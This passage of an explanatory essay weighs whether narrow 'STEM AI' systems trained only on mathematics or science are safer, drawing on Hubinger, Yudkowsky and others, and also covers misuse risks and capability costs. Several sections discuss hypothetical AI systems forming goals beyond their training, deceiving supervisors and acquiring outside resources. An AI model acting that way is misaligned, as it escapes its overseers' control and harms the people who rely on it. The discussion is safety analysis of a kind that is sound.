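Hubinger sees two options. The developer could try to prevent the model from searching internally for the best way to achieve a goal. This might be hard, since the small Sokoban agents learned to search for routes although nobody designed them to plan. Alternatively, the developer could allow internal search but ensure that it is myopic, meaning that the model chooses its output by comparing it with a fixed standard, not by predicting its effects. In either case, the model's lack of representations of humans might help, since a model that has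 to represent agents such as people may be more likely to act like an agent itself.

Neither option prevents people from running a program that the model has written. To prevent this, the developer would have to inspect the program as well, or restrict the model to outputs that can't learn, such as a proof or the shape of a molecule.

### Whether a mathematics-only system could have goals about the world

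A system with no goals outside mathematics would have no reason to deceive anyone, and its knowledge of people would matter less. Researchers disagree about whether training on mathematics alone would ensure such a system.

The argument that a narrow system will stay ignorant of the world starts with what training rewards. A network rewarded only for proving theorems gains nothing from modeling electricity supplies or governments, and any capacity it used for that would be unavailable for mathematics. It also has no evidence that these things exist, since the axioms of arithmetic don't imply that there is a planet with computers on it.

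The opposing case is that training doesn't determine goals precisely. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares training with evolution. Evolution "trained" early humans to reproduce, but most people have no drive to have as many children as possible, and few rushed to use sperm and egg banks. A prover might likewise end up with a goal that matched its reward only under training conditions. More computing power would help with almost any such goal, so the system could have a reason to acquire resources in the outside world if it learned that the outside world existed.

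Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, takes a position between these two in remarks quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*. He thinks a system might be able to prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach by "memorizing tons of relatively shallow patterns" from self-play and searching very deeply, without being an agent in any worrying sense. But he describes human mathematics as "very much about goals", because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. People also seem to use the same general abilities to prove theorems as to make tools and deal with each other, so a system that learned to do mathematics as people do might be able to apply its abilities elsewhere.

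The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Evolution never selected our ancestors for proving theorems, so human mathematicians have to use abilities that evolved for other purposes, including social ones. A network trained from scratch on formal proofs has no older social abilities to use.

Gillen and Barnett would probably not make an exception for mathematics. They argue that an AI which can overcome many new obstacles must choose its actions for their outcomes, since nobody can specify the right steps in advance. Their examples of sufficiently difficult projects include proving Fermat's Last Theorem. They also mention that a mathematical AI would have to communicate extremely complicated results to people, and might have to invent concepts that suit human intuition to do so.

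But a prover could plan for an outcome entirely within mathematics, such as proving a lemma, just as the Sokoban agents planned routes for boxes. Some provers also don't need to explain their proofs. Yudkowsky's more hopeful remarks concern a system that outputs proofs for a machine to check. If people also want to understand the proofs, the developer has to train the system on explanations that people find clear, and that training encourages it to learn what they find confusing.

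Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people having different systems in mind. A network with fixed weights that receives formal statements and returns formal proofs has little information from which it could form a goal about the world. The case for worry is much stronger for a system that continues to learn, works on many kinds of problems and talks to people about them. Experiments on small agents can't settle how systems between these extremes would behave, especially if they were much more capable than any person.

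### Harm that requires no knowledge of people

The third premise is the weakest, because a system doesn't have to deceive anyone to do harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that some risks, such as people losing control of AI, depend on general systems. But someone with expertise and bad intentions could develop a new biological weapon with the help of a model that is powerful only in biology. The model could know nothing about people's beliefs and plans, since its user supplies the intention. Evo 2's developers recognised this kind of risk when they withheld some viral genomes from it.

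Nielsen (2025) makes a more general version of this point about superintelligent AI. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power such systems confer and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. People who find a rogue AI implausible may therefore dismiss the danger for the wrong reason.

Even a system limited to pure mathematics can give its users power. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes making the world safer by using a theorem prover to earn large sums of money, then funding an international organisation that detects and stops dangerous AI research. To gather intelligence, the organisation would use the prover to attack common forms of encryption and find unknown security flaws in software. The post presents these abilities as advantages, but a criminal group with the same prover would have them too.

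Narrow systems can also cause accidents. *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?* gives the example of the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour, and automated trading moved too fast for people to react. It adds that people who rely on an automatic system lose practice and may be unable to take over when it fails. Similarly, a medical network that misses disease in young patients can harm them even if it has no representation of the doctors who trust it.

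A system's ignorance of people thus protects against one kind of danger, in which the system works against its supervisors. This protection may still be very valuable. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so removing it would make those outcomes less likely even if the total number of accidents stayed the same. But a law that exempted every narrow system would also exempt a model designed to make viruses more infectious. A sensible exemption would have to depend on what a system can do within its field as well as how many fields it covers.

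### The cost in capability

A safe design has little effect if developers have strong reasons to build something else. Hubinger calls this perhaps one of the biggest problems for STEM AI, since a system that only solves scientific problems can't do most of the work people want advanced AI to do. But Hubinger also suggests that advances in fields such as protein folding and nanotechnology could be worth more than anything else advanced AI might produce, and could help cure major diseases.

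STEM AI couldn't help researchers make other AI systems act as people want, because its safety depends on not considering people. Hubinger worries that it might therefore speed up technology, and with it the development of more dangerous AI, without making that AI any safer. The developer could use it for projects that might help indirectly, such as simulating a human brain, but it isn't clear how well this would work.

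Kumar and Garrabrant see a related problem in telling the system what to do, because people leave most of their wishes unstated. Someone who asks for a cheap bridge also wants it to last, to look acceptable and not to poison the river. A system needs a complete specification unless it has a model of people that lets it fill in such wishes. Mathematics avoids this problem better than most subjects because a formal statement already specifies what counts as a proof, whereas an engineering project rarely has a precise definition of success.

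Keeping a system narrow may also make it worse at its task. In 2024, a narrow system, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, was among the best at geometry, solving 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It combined a program for logical deduction with a language model trained from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated examples, without human proofs. By late 2026, the strongest mathematical systems are general models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models work on research problems in mathematics, but they also write software and discuss almost any subject, and they have learned from enormous amounts of human text.

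General models have an advantage over narrow provers because they can use mathematics written in ordinary language. There is far more of it than of mathematics in a form that a computer can check, and much of it explains why a method works or where it has failed. A general model can also read a problem as a mathematician would state it, look for related ideas in other fields and write programs to test a guess. A narrow prover trained by reward has to discover useful methods through search, although it can check each attempt automatically.

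In the natural sciences, many of the leading models for predicting the structure of molecules or the effects of changes in DNA are still trained on structures and sequences, as AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 were. For these tasks, a developer can avoid text about people with little loss of performance. General models are better at work that involves reading papers, forming hypotheses, writing code and planning experiments. They can also use a narrow model when they need a prediction, and the combined system then has all the general model's information about people.

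So the best mathematical results of 2026 have not come from STEM AI in the strict sense. A company could train one of its general models further on proofs and block every other use. The product might suit Drexler's proposal if its tasks and resources were bounded, but like other specialised general models, it would probably keep most of its earlier knowledge of people. To limit an exemption to systems ignorant of people, regulators would have to examine all of a model's training data, including the data used to train any earlier model it was built on.
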